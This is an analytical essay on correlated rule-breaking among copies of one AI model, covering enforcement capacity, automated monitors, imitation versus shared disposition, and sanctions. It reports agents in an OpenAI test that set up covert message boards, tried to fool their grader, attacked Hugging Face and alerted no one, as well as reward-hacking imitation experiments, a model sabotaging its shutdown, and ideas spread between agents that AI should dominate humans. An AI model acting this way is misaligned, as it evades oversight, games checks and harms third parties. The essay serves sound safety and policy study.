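Engineers have had this problem for decades with equipment that is supposed to fail independently. *Estimators for the Binomial Failure Rate Common Cause Model* (Atwood, 1980) works with a model that W. E. Vesely had proposed and applied to the control rods of nuclear reactors. In this model, each component occasionally fails by itself. Shocks also hit the whole system at random times, and each component then fails with the same probability. The common-cause fleet is a simple case in which the trigger condition is the shock and copies break the rule only when a shock occurs. A more realistic version would add a few background violations every day.

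Atwood also explains why records can hide a common cause. One report said that 96 control rods had failed to insert fully because oil had leaked past 96 independent piston seals. Atwood did not believe this was a coincidence and assumed the reporter had missed a common cause. An enforcement office that opens 1,000 separate files could make the same mistake by recording a separate explanation in each.

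Estimates from past incidents can be biased too. An investigator recognises a shared trigger only if at least two copies break the rule, so the mildest triggers go unnoticed. Suppose a firm has 20 copies and, on average, 10% of them break the rule after a trigger. About 39% of triggers will produce one violation or none. In the incidents that the firm recognises as shared, about 14% of copies will have broken the rule on average. The firm will therefore overestimate how severe triggers are and underestimate how often they occur.

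In *Techniques to Evaluate the Importance of Common Cause Degradation*, Darby (2011) considers nuclear weapons that age in the same way. With 1,000 weapons, each with a 10% chance of failure, the chance that 130 or more fail is 0.13% if they fail independently. If a single fault affects them all, that chance is 10%, because either all 1,000 fail or none do. Each weapon is 90% reliable in both cases, so Darby recommends setting limits on how many can fail together as well as on the failure rate of each one.

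His quick check assumes that every item exposed to a shared fault will fail. If the resulting number is acceptable, no urgent work is needed. An official can adapt this by comparing the number of copies that one trigger condition can reach with the number of cases the office can handle before they lapse. In the example, one condition can reach 10,000 copies and the office can handle perhaps 50 cases, so the fleet needs the full calculation.

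Banks use a different model for loans, developed by Vasicek and Gordy. Each borrower has a hidden score, √r · F + √(1 − r) · ε, and defaults if the score falls below a threshold. F is the state of the economy, which all borrowers share, and ε is the borrower's own luck. A higher r gives the economy more weight and makes defaults cluster more. F can be slightly bad or very bad, whereas a shock in the engineering model either happens or does not. The engineering model therefore suits a database failure better, while the credit model suits a gradual increase in the difficulty of the copies' tasks.

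### Choosing the inputs

The share of triggered copies that break the rule is the easiest input to measure, using repeated runs. Where nobody has tested the situation, published tests can give a pessimistic starting point. *Fig* (2026) built scenarios to bring out behaviour such as betrayal and sabotage, and models attempted such behaviour in 45% of episodes on average across them. At that rate, a bad day would produce about 4,500 violations, or 90 days' work. Ordinary trigger conditions may be much milder than these scenarios.

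An official also has to estimate how many copies the trigger condition affects. If a database failure affects a random 30% of the fleet and 10% of those copies break the rule, a bad day produces about 300 cases and ρ is only about 0.03. The official should be able to make a reasonable estimate from records of which copies use which database, prompt or tool.

The frequency of bad days is harder to determine. Records of database failures can help, but a fleet's own record of violations may be misleading for a long time. A fleet that averages one bad day in 100 has a 37% chance of having none in its first 100 days. The observed rate would then be zero, and the office might decide to cut its staff. Ruling out a rate of one in 100 with 95% confidence takes about 300 days without a bad day.

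The table compares four fleets, each averaging 10 violations a day. The last row uses a simple model from *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026), in which the copies all share one outcome with probability ρ and otherwise act independently.

| Fleet | ρ | Standard deviation | Violations on a bad day | Chance of a bad day within a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 3.2 | No bad days | Practically none |
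| Common cause, 10% violate | 0.1 | 100 | 1,000 | 97% |
| All copies always act alike | 1 | 316 | 10,000 | 31% |
| Usually independent, occasionally all alike | 0.1 | 100 | 10,000 | 4% |

An official who looks only at the average cannot tell these fleets apart. One who assumes ρ is zero will plan for the first row and be unprepared for the others. Assuming ρ is one is also a mistake if the copies work in different contexts, because the office would prepare for 10,000 violations about once every three years when it actually faces 1,000 violations three or four times a year.

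Even a correct ρ is not enough to predict how often bad days occur. The second and fourth fleets have the same average, standard deviation and effective number, but one has a bad day every few months and the other about once in 28 years. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) gives a smaller example with three components that each succeed 60% of the time. Any two components succeed together equally often in both of the cases it constructs, but the chance that all three succeed is 39% in one case and 33% in the other. More data of the same kind did not help. With 2,000 observations, a lower limit from a standard model held in 2 out of 200 trials, when it should have held in about 95% of them.

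For staffing, it is therefore better to estimate the number of violations on a bad day directly, by multiplying the number of copies a trigger reaches by the share that will violate the rule. The correlation coefficient is more useful for explaining why a larger fleet is no safer.

### Is the correlation near one?

Federal Reserve researchers Nagaraj and Lee (2026) make a stronger claim than the example. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, they write that a fleet of agents built on one base model has "failure correlation near one". They conclude that a firm should get no credit for spreading its risk over many such agents.

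The correlation is much lower in their own simulation, which uses the credit model with r set to 0.55 and an attack that triggers 3% of episodes. The 0.55 applies to the hidden scores, and the resulting correlation between two agents' triggers is about 0.21. The correlation between their harmful financial episodes is lower still, at roughly 0.07 before any safeguards, because a triggered agent sometimes does no harm and an untriggered one sometimes does.

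The simulated losses follow a similar pattern. A single agent needs a reserve of $2,245 against a severe loss. In a fleet of 256, each agent needs $153 if the agents are independent and $782 if they share one model. Sharing a model makes the reserve about five times as large, which is a serious cost. But spreading the risk across the fleet still reduces the reserve by about two thirds from the $2,245 each agent would need if their losses coincided completely.

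Nagaraj and Lee say that all their numbers are illustrative, so the simulation cannot establish what happens in real fleets. Their main theorem is better supported because it doesn't require a correlation near one. It shows that any common shock sets a minimum for expected shortfall, the average loss over the worst outcomes, that remains however large the fleet becomes. In the example, an average of about 10% of all copies break the rule on the worst 1% of days, whether there are 10,000 copies or a million.

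Experiments with real models have found high correlations when copies receive the same task. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested 13 fairly small open models on mathematics, science and general knowledge questions. The correlation between copies' correct answers ranged from 0.53 to 0.97 and averaged 0.78. At the correlations they report for each model, 30 copies had an effective number between 1.07 and 1.53.

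Bhardwaj and colleagues gave 6,000 assignments to pairs of copies of one Mistral model. The first copy failed 39% of them and the second failed 37%. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed on about 15% of the assignments. Instead, both failed on 36%, and the correlation between their failures was 0.92. The first copy passed its work to the second, which could have spread its errors, but without that handover, both copies still failed more than 80% of the assignments that either one failed.

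The correlation is sometimes lower. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran AI agents up to 64 times on each question and found correlations between 0.30 and 0.77. The lowest was for GPT-4o on the hardest tasks, where it succeeded 6.6% of the time and about 70% of the variation was between attempts at the same question. The newer GPT-5 was more consistent.

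These studies measured mistakes on shared questions, but a working fleet usually handles many different tasks. The studies therefore support a correlation near one for some models under identical conditions, but not for fleets in general. For violations, ρ comes close to one only if a trigger reaches nearly every copy and nearly all of them then break the rule. The scenario in which DeepSeek V4 tampered with records in all 20 runs could bring ρ close to one if a whole fleet encountered it on the same day.

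### If enforcement is automated too

*From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) warns that UK regulators may find it hard to scale up enforcement against AI agents. They could use AI too. *A Criminology of Machines* (2025) suggests "policing agents" that watch other AI systems in real time and intervene when their behaviour crosses a set threshold. In cybersecurity, automated systems already detect and neutralise malicious software faster than people could. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes AI agents that could issue traffic citations from camera footage and might eventually decide which laws to enforce.

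This reply removes much of the problem in the example. If an automated checker can examine the work of all 10,000 copies every day and handle any violation within seconds, the 20-day backlog disappears. Capacity for the peak also becomes much cheaper, because the office can rent computing power for a few hours instead of employing trained investigators all year.

Some cases will still need a person, perhaps because the sanction is severe or the facts are unclear. If one case in ten does, a bad day with 1,000 cases leaves 100 for an office that can handle 50. The checker would have to settle 95% of cases alone for the office to keep up.

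False alarms could create more work than the violations do. If the checker wrongly flags 1% of copies each day, it produces about 100 false alarms on an ordinary day with no violations. An office that must review every flag would then fall behind every day instead of a few times a year. With a false alarm rate of 0.1%, it would have only about 10 to review. In the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), an AI judge flagged a small proportion of interactions as sabotage of research. Human reviewers found that all of these flags were false alarms, mostly because the models had given reasonable explanations for poor but harmless choices.

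A checker's mistakes can also have a common cause. If it misses 10% of violations independently, about 100 of the 1,000 will escape on a bad day. If it has a 10% chance of not recognising that day's type of violation, either none will escape or all 1,000 will. The condition that triggers the violations may also disable the checker. When the lift database is down, a checker that relies on it can't tell an invented brake figure from a true one. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) adds that AI monitors are exposed to the same risks as the agents they watch, a particular concern if both use the same model.

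The same work points out that monitoring finds problems but doesn't prevent them. How much this matters depends on when the check happens. A checker that reads inspection reports a day after their release can only find the false ones, while one that holds reports until it has checked them can stop the false ones from being released. Nagaraj and Lee prove that no amount of review is enough against severe irreversible harm if review cannot stop the harmful act, and they acknowledge that the result weakens if it can. In the example, a checker that blocked 95% of violations before they took effect would leave about 50 on a bad day, which the office could only just handle.

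## Tell a shared disposition from imitation and coordination

On the bad day in the staffing example, a trigger condition reached all 10,000 copies and 1,000 of them broke the rule, each acting on its own. The enforcement office would see only the 1,000 violations. It could see the same number if one copy broke the rule and 999 imitated it, or if the copies planned the violations by exchanging messages. Cutting the links between copies would prevent most of the violations in those two situations, but none if the copies had acted separately.

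### Three ways of violating together

When the copies have a common cause for breaking a rule, each responds separately to the same circumstance, as the lift-inspection copies did when their database failed. *Imitation* means a copy breaks the rule because it has seen another copy do so. An inspection copy might open a finished report, notice that the software accepted an invented brake figure, and then invent one too. *Coordination* means copies fit their actions together. They can do this by message, for example by agreeing to enter the same figure. They could also coordinate without messages if each reasons that the others will choose as it does.

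| Cause | Isolated copies | Timing | Remedy that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common cause | Violate as often as connected ones | Violations begin when the trigger condition reaches each copy | Remove the trigger condition or change the disposition |
| Imitation | Violate less often | Violations begin after copies have seen one, and spread along the links between them | Hide or remove violations quickly, and warn the other copies |
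| Coordination by message | Cannot take part | Violations follow messages, often with a division of work | Close the channel and stop the organisers |
| Coordination by expecting others to choose alike | Violate as often as connected ones | Violations coincide without any message | Make it costly for all to violate together |

### Coordination without communication

Kleiman's car park shows how copies might coordinate without messages. A commuter who takes the others' choices as fixed has no reason to park illegally while everyone else parks legally. But if the commuters were 1,000 copies of one model, each would expect the rest to choose as it does. Parking legally would cost each copy $10, while parking illegally together would bring an expected fine of $3 each, so every copy would park illegally. The tipping point of 300 illegal parkers would not prevent this, because the copies would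 pass it in one step.

Closing message channels would not help. The authority would need a penalty that doesn't depend on writing 1,000 tickets, such as closing the car park to everyone the next day.

Isolated copies behave the same way whether they share a disposition to park illegally or are each counting on the others to do it too. To find out which, an official could tell some copies that no others exist. A copy that merely has the disposition should park illegally as often as before, while one that was counting on the others should stop.

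There is little evidence that current models break rules for this reason. In Anthropic's experiments, agents chose the same project name without consulting each other, but they could have done that without thinking about the other agents. The prisoner's dilemma result is slight evidence against this explanation. Players who expect their opponents to make the same choice they do are better off cooperating, yet the agents in that game betrayed each other at the same moment. They may not have known, though, that they were playing against copies.

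### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI describes this as the first known case of a group of automated agents acting offensively without authorisation. The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, worked at OpenAI for six days with a researcher from Redwood Research. They had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's reasoning and actions.

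The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible. Agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat, and some found that they could leave notes for one another in an internal service that supplied software packages. About 1,200 agents used the main message board that resulted, posting more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July.

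In much of their joint work, the agents tried to fool the program that would score them. On 11 July, agents began breaking into Hugging Face's systems, largely hoping to learn how that program worked. About 700 eventually took part. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined, though some may have done so only briefly. Many agents' runs ended together early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day.

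Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. METR found one that refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. That finding came from scans of only 10 to 30 transcripts, so there may have been other refusals. Another agent avoided actions that could have damaged Hugging Face's machines, but kept using access it should not have had.

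Agents on the board occasionally restrained one another. One considered writing to a real researcher to ask for access to data, and asked the other agents for consent. Another refused, saying it would be manipulation, and the first agent dropped the idea.

No agent alerted a person. METR searched all the transcripts and found that only three to six agents, fewer than one in 200, considered it. According to the AI system that analysed these cases, some of the agents thought reporting was not their task and others saw no easy way to do it. Some instead raised the problem on the message board, which they treated as an authority. Enforcement against people often starts with a witness who does not share the offender's disposition, but there was no such witness among the 1,300 agents.

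### What the agents had in common

Agents set up message boards more than once. In May, during a training run, an agent that needed a missing file left a note asking others to upload it, and a board grew from notes like this. OpenAI replaced the service on 6 July, which erased the messages, and restarted its tests the next day. Agents had a new board running within a day of the restart. About five hours later, an agent that did not know about that board started another, which became the main one.

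These agents could not have copied the erased messages, but they may have learned the habit in training. OpenAI reports that it trained the main model involved while the original board existed. The company reviewed past training runs and found that agents had occasionally used improvised channels and that training had reinforced this. So agents may have first picked up the habit from each other's notes, and training may then have made it part of the model. In that case, the habit would have been a shared disposition by July, even though it began as imitation.

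Task difficulty was another shared cause. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other task. Agents also took part more often when OpenAI let them reason for longer.

Other researchers have reproduced parts of this behaviour with different models. Slocum, Palan and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI-HuggingFace*, gave single agents impossible tasks in a simulated version of OpenAI's environment. GLM 5.2, a model from another developer, tried unauthorised ways round the restrictions in all 64 runs of one task. It voiced doubts about this in only two runs, but it objected to making up the missing data in 47.

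Asking other agents for help was much rarer in these tests, but it became far more common when the researchers added a line to the instructions saying the model had been trained to collaborate. OpenAI had trained the main model in the incident to work with other agents, which may explain why its copies sought each other out so readily. The tendency can also change between versions. In another task, GLM 5.2 reasoned about other agents 2% of the time, compared with 92% for its successor, GLM 5.3.

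*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) describes an experiment with 70 copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 running in separate containers. The copies could not finish their task, and a note said that a key they needed had gone to another agent by mistake. They asked for help on a channel they had not been assigned. Because the note gave them an obvious reason to contact other agents, the experiment is better evidence of a shared response to that situation than of a general urge to form groups.

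### What passed between them

The clearest sign of influence is the timing of the attack. Early on 11 July, one agent found a way to read private files at Hugging Face. A second agent reproduced the method and posted it on the board. The share of active agents taking part in the attack then rose from about 20% to over 90% within hours, as hundreds left other projects to join. The impossible tasks alone would not explain why so many agents switched to the same target just after that message.

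Agents also used messages to organise the work. One agent became a coordinator and sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had at some point received work that originated with it. Other agents gave up their own chance of passing the test so that the group could learn about the scoring program. Neither a common cause nor imitation would easily explain a sacrifice that helps only others.

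Still, the rise to 90% does not show how many agents joined because others had, since the message told agents both that the attack worked and that others were joining. An AI system classified the reasons of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, allowing several reasons for each. Its categories did not include an expectation that copies would choose alike. Of the 100 agents, 97 wanted information about the scoring program or access to it, 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of work, and 21 wanted to help other agents. So nearly all the agents had the same aim before the message arrived, and the message may have shown them a new way to pursue it.

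In one agent's reasoning, both causes appear together: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

Shared weights may also have made coordination easier. METR noticed that agents often understood messages that seemed too short to make sense alone, perhaps because the same or similar models were working on similar tasks. Agents also invented some conventions separately. One agent created a personal mailbox on 9 July, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent had the same idea, apparently on its own. The convention later spread to other agents, including one that inspected an existing mailbox and copied the pattern.

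Even the agents could mistake imitation for independent discovery. Other agents were following the example of the main board's founder, but when the founder saw their replies, it concluded that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time.

### Who was on the board

The 90% figure applies to a selected group. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's review of these incidents, William Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. Such an agent may have needed little persuasion. Most of the agents that OpenAI launched never joined the board. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, a low reading of "tens of thousands", the 700 attackers were 3.5% of the total.

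That percentage doesn't measure the disposition either, because many of the other agents had tasks they could solve or never saw the board. Nobody knows what share of randomly chosen copies would have joined if they had all been stuck and seen the same messages.

About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and about 5% ran on a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Both models had reduced safeguards so that the test would show their full abilities. In later tests, OpenAI found that its production instructions and software could reduce attacks on infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The incident is therefore a poor guide to how often the released product would attack infrastructure.

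GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, also did much of METR's counting, and METR caught several of its mistakes. METR did not notice the model lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed. The participant count is probably more reliable than the reasons given for joining, because METR could trace nearly all of a random sample of 100 messages to the agents that wrote them.

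Anderson argues that *context-dependent misalignment*, in which a model pursues a harmful aim only in certain situations, can be dangerous too, although researchers have worried more about models that secretly hold one aim everywhere. This is because once one copy starts pursuing a harmful aim in a given situation, others are likely to do the same, so a large group could change suddenly without any earlier plan. A safety argument based on the model having no lasting hidden aim would not cover this risk, though Anderson considers it less dangerous than deliberate, coordinated scheming.

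In Anderson's account, the change can pass from agent to agent or come from something in their shared surroundings. This is close to the difference between imitation and a common cause, and an official would need to know which had happened before deciding whether to separate the copies or alter their surroundings. Anderson says it is still unclear how strong the spread between OpenAI's agents is.

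### The same task, alone and together

Researchers could separate these causes by giving copies the same impossible task and instructions, then randomly assigning them to work alone or with access to a shared board. If 10% of the isolated copies and 60% of the connected ones broke the rule, contact would account for 50 of the 60 percentage points. A third group could work alone but receive the successful method without being told that another agent had used it. If 60% of that group also broke the rule, knowing the method would be enough to explain the increase.

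Fifty boards with 20 copies each would give a much better estimate in this experiment than a single board with 1,000 connected copies. Copies on the same board would influence one another, so on a single board one chance event early on could decide the result for all 1,000.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran experiments of this kind with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. An honest agent could report the fault or submit code that failed the test. An agent could pass the test only by writing code that the instructions forbade, which Vaid counted as cheating.

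When agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Other agents with the same weights worked in teams that shared a record of each member's submissions and whether the system had accepted them. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

In the first round, 33% of team members cheated, although the record was still empty and they had nothing to imitate. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Single agents given that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents without it cheated in 4 of 68. Someone who compared the 7% with the 33% might have blamed teamwork for an effect of the wording. The sentence was a common cause that an operator could remove without separating the agents.

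Vaid also examined why an accepted cheat influenced agents so much. It showed them a method that worked, but its acceptance could also look like permission. Showing single agents a working cheat, without saying where it came from, raised cheating from 4 to 12 cases in 60. In another experiment, 96% of agents copied a cheat marked as accepted, and 68% still copied it when an added line said that an audit had reversed the decision. Acceptance clearly mattered, but agents still knew the method after the acceptance was withdrawn.

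Rejecting cheats from the start helped more, but it didn't stop the cheating. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw them went on to cheat. An official who leaves rejected work where other copies can read it may therefore spread the method.

Warnings from honest agents could greatly reduce cheating. In teams with one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody warned them, 12 after one warning, and 2 after two. In another experiment, the cheating rate after a warning was 20% when the example of cheating had no label, but 82% when the record showed it as accepted. Warnings seem to work best before a violation has publicly succeeded.

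Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and the record did not label any work as accepted. Cheating rose from 11% of agents in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. It reached 44% among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% among the rest. A common cause acting on each agent separately would not produce this pattern, since agents throughout the network had the same kind of task. Posted warnings kept the final rate of cheating to 12%.

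The influence did not always last. In the team experiments, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again in the same conversation, on a new problem with an empty record. The rate was 32% among agents whose first problem also had an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, close to the level without exposure. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. Restarting copies may remove much of what they picked up from others, but it would not change a disposition in the weights.

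Models also differed sharply. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that in another study an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so neither result shows that one developer's models generally resist imitation. All the experiments used programming problems with a faulty test, and most began with a cheat that the researcher had planted. They show that imitation can be powerful, but don't measure how often a first cheat appears in ordinary work.

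### Ideas that pass from agent to agent

Agents can also influence each other through ideas, rather than examples of a successful violation. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas that lead an agent to pass them on. They gave one agent in a team of six an idea and instructions to spread it, then checked what the others had written in their memory files. The ideas ranged from mostly harmless ones, such as a love of whales, to the idea that AI systems should dominate humans.

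The harmful ideas generally spread less well. The idea about AI dominance spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, but not among those on Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. A brief warning in the standing prompt protected agents almost completely. The researchers had used another AI system to refine the wording over many rounds until it spread well, so ideas that arise by accident may be less contagious. They concluded that the risk is real but currently limited.

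They also tested longer chains, in which two agents met briefly and kept only their files afterwards. If an agent meets m others and passes an idea to each with probability p, it passes the idea to pm of them on average. The number of agents picking up the idea can keep growing only if pm is greater than 1. With a p of 16%, each agent would have to meet at least seven others. An operator could stop such an idea by limiting contacts or by lowering p with a warning. The ideas often changed as agents retold them, and some lost their original content while continuing to spread.

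Influence can also pass through messages that look harmless. Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Thought Virus*, arranged six agents in a chain and told the first to favour a three-digit number. In the model they used, that number was linked to a preference for lions. The researchers discarded the few conversations that mentioned lions, yet agents further down the chain named the lion as their favourite animal more often than usual.

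The link between a number and an animal is specific to each model, so this kind of influence requires the agents to run on the same model. Someone who read every message might conclude that the agents had acted independently, but comparing them with isolated copies would reveal the influence.

The effect weakened along the chain. With the strongest number, the first agent named lions about 1,386 times as often as usual and the last about nine times as often. The usual rate must have been below 0.1%, since no rate can exceed 100%, so the last agent must still have named lions in fewer than 1% of its answers. The main results came from a small model released in 2024. They show hidden influence is possible, but don't suggest it could have produced a rise from 20% to over 90%.

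### When both causes operate

A weak shared disposition can lead one copy to break a rule, and many others can then imitate it. Suppose 1,600 copies work on problems like Vaid's in 100 separate teams of 16. If each copy worked in isolation, 7% would cheat, or 112 copies. The chance that at least one member of a team cheats without seeing an example is 1 − 0.93¹⁶, or about 69%. If the system accepts that cheat and 94% of the remaining members copy it, the expected number of cheaters across all teams is about 1,040.

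An official who had tested the copies only in isolation would have planned for 112 cases. To estimate the load on a bad day, officials therefore need a violation rate measured under the conditions in which the copies work. If the copies can see each other's results at work, they should be able to see them in the test.

The same figures help in choosing a remedy. Reducing the disposition from 7% to 1% while leaving the teams connected would cut the expected number of violations to about 224. Isolating the copies without changing the disposition would cut the number to 112, though the copies would lose whatever they gained from working together. Doing both would leave about 16.

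## Choose whom to sanction and judge whether it deters

Suppose an enforcement office has established that 1,000 of a company's 10,000 copies of an AI model broke a rule on the same day because of a disposition they all share, and it has to decide whom to sanction. A prison sentence stops a burglar from breaking into more houses and may also warn other people. A sanction for the copies' violations may have neither effect, depending on who bears it.

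| Target | Removes the disposition | Warns others | Practical for thousands of violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The copies that broke the rule | No | Only if someone informs the other copies | Hardly, since the office has to identify each one |
| Every copy of the model | Only if the developer retrains the model | Yes, other developers and users | Yes, with one order |
| The deploying company | No, but the company can remove the trigger condition or change models | Yes, other companies | Yes, if few companies are involved |
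| The developer | Yes, if it retrains the model | Yes, other developers | Yes, but the losses may exceed its assets |

### Ending a single copy

Shutting down a copy that invented a brake figure doesn't change the model's weights. The operator can start a replacement from the same weights, and it will be just as likely to invent a figure. The other copies don't learn from the shutdown either, because they have no memory of it and it doesn't change their inputs.

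The sanction will often come too late to affect even the copy it is meant for. A copy that writes one report may run for ten minutes, while the office needs 20 days to get through the cases from a bad day.

Knowing in advance that the penalty is shutdown might not deter a copy. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) discusses tests from 2025 in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Models that resisted shutdown did so more often when the prompt said that no other copy existed and that they would never run again. The paper takes this as a sign that some models' concern for themselves extends to their copies. If so, a copy has less reason to avoid shutdown while thousands of others keep running. A copy that does resist shutdown might respond to the threat by hiding its violation.

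### Telling every copy about the penalty

An operator can tell all 10,000 copies about a sanction by adding a sentence to the standing prompt, which each copy receives at its next task. Okamoto, Erol and Erol tested whether such sentences deter rule-breaking in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026). They had twelve models each act as a purchasing assistant in a simulated company and told them about an environmental regulation for purchases above $1,000. The cheapest supplier with the required certificate charged $5,200, and the cheapest without it charged $2,800. Each model answered each version of the prompt 25 times.

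When the prompt stated the regulation as a requirement and mentioned no penalty, ten of the twelve models complied every time. When the researchers added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, compliance fell from 100% to 34% for Gemini 3 Flash and to 48% for Gemma 4, while five models still complied every time. Gemini returned to 100% when the prompt described an audit as likely and the fine as $7,200.

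Okamoto and her co-authors compare this with Gneezy and Rustichini's study of day-care centres. Parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine for it, apparently because they treated the fine as the price of being late.

This result is awkward for an operator facing enforcement swamping. An operator with 1,000 violations and the capacity to handle 50 cases could not honestly describe the risk without saying that a sanction was unlikely, which is close to the wording that reduced compliance. For models that respond like Gemini, Okamoto and colleagues recommend stating the rule without any figures for the penalty.

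News of a sanction against someone else worked better. Grok 4.1 Fast complied 8% of the time with a neutrally worded regulation and a small fine, but 92% of the time when the prompt added that a peer company had been fined. Gemini's compliance rose from 12% to 80%, though GLM 4.7 Flash's hardly changed. One real sanction could therefore warn a whole fleet if somebody writes it into the prompt. Saying that a peer had escaped an audit clearly lowered compliance in two models.

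In these tests, the company would have paid the fine, and the agent lost nothing whichever supplier it chose. The experiment measured how a sentence about enforcement affected the agent, and that effect may last only while the sentence stays in the prompt. With 25 runs, each rate is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way.

Retraining can have a more lasting effect on the copies, because a developer can use the record of a violation to train the model not to repeat it. This can work even if no copy responds to threats, so it is closer to repairing a faulty product than to deterrence.

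### When to treat copies as one offender

With one order, the office could make the company suspend all 10,000 copies, which would stop the violations for as long as the suspension lasted. Punishing a whole town for the acts of a few residents is unjust because most residents are innocent. That objection is weaker when the copies all have the same disposition, but the users have done nothing wrong and would lose the service.

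Arbel and his co-authors offer a way to decide when copies should count as one offender. They imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, and an authority that always blames Anna. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty, so the authority has to find out which twin committed the offence. But suppose each twin is content as long as either of them gets what she wants. Anna will then confess to Betty's offences so that Betty can carry on, and the authority can deter them only by punishing both.

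The right target therefore depends on the copies' goals. Some copies might share a goal, such as getting every lift inspected, and not care which of them does the work. Others might each aim to finish their own report. Identical weights don't determine which kind of goal copies have, as Anthropic showed in an experiment where copies sabotaged each other.

Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identification. *Thin* identity connects each AI action to a person or company that may have to answer for it. *Thick* identity divides AI systems into lasting agents, each with coherent goals, so that a sanction affects the agent whose behaviour it is meant to change.

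They think thin identity is not enough because an employer cannot foresee or watch everything an employee does. If a Walmart employee goes on a killing spree, it may be right to hold Walmart liable, but the employee knew the plan and could have chosen not to carry it out. AI agents also make many decisions that nobody reviews, and their goals come from a mix of training, instructions and surroundings that no person fully controls.

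One argument that sanctions can work on AI agents starts from how agents already behave. An agent that finds its hardware too slow may move the work to another machine. A legal penalty could likewise steer an agent towards a different course, even if the agent isn't conscious and feels no fear. For this to work, the penalty must hinder the agent's goal, and the agent must learn of it while running. Shutting down a copy after it has finished its report meets neither condition.

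The purchasing experiment partly supports this argument. Gemini's compliance fell when breaking the rule looked cheap and recovered when it looked expensive, as one would expect of an agent that weighs costs. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS complied in all 25 runs whether or not the prompt mentioned the small fine, so such a fine could not have improved its compliance there.

### Corporations run by copies

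Arbel, Goldstein and Salib propose a new legal form, the algorithmic corporation or *A-corp*, which people would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property, make contracts and face lawsuits in its own name. Its AI manager would hold a secure digital key and could issue limited permissions to other AI systems, such as permission to spend up to $100. Every legally valid action would carry a digital signature, which investigators could trace through a public registry to the corporation and its owners.

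An A-corp that breaks a rule risks losing its assets. AI systems need money and computing power for almost any goal, so a corporation that pays damages can do less afterwards. Its managers would therefore have reason to give broad powers only to systems that share their goals. Corporations that chose badly would run out of money. Over time, the authors expect the surviving corporations to behave like coherent agents, so officials would not have to work out how many agents each one contains.

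In May 2026, Argentina's government sent its congress a bill for "Automated Companies" run by AI agents. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, by the same three authors, supports the bill's rule that such a company must pay from its assets for harm its agents cause. But the bill doesn't create a registry of keys or require disclosure of owners, so a victim may be unable to find out which company's agents were responsible.

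Suppose 1,000 A-corps each use ten copies of one model to write inspection reports, and all of them depend on the database that fails. If each copy has a 10% chance of inventing a figure, there will be about 1,000 violations, the same as in a single fleet of 10,000 copies. About 650 of the corporations will have at least one violation (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65). Dividing the copies among separate corporations does not change the model's weights, so the copies would still break the rule together.

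The corporate form would help after a violation because a registered corporation still exists when its copies have finished their work. The office could therefore spend 20 days on the cases without losing track of who was responsible. The prospect of damages might also lead some AI managers to check brake figures against a second source before releasing a report. But managers that all run on the same model and face the same costs may all reach the same conclusion, so if the expected damages were slightly less than the cost of checking, hardly any of the 1,000 corporations would check. This is the sudden switch that Kleiman described for identical, perfectly rational offenders.

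Bankruptcy would not reliably remove the disposition either, because the roughly 350 corporations without a violation would mostly have avoided one by luck. Selection can favour corporations with better checks or a different model, but only if the corporations differ in these ways.

The paper considers the objection that an AI system might behave well until it is powerful enough to pursue harmful aims. It argues that A-corps would keep the system's resources where courts can seize them and give the system a lawful way to acquire more. It adds that other A-corps that profit from a stable legal order would have a reason to stop it. This last defence is weak if the other A-corps run copies of the same model, because whatever led one to pursue harmful aims could lead many to do so at once.

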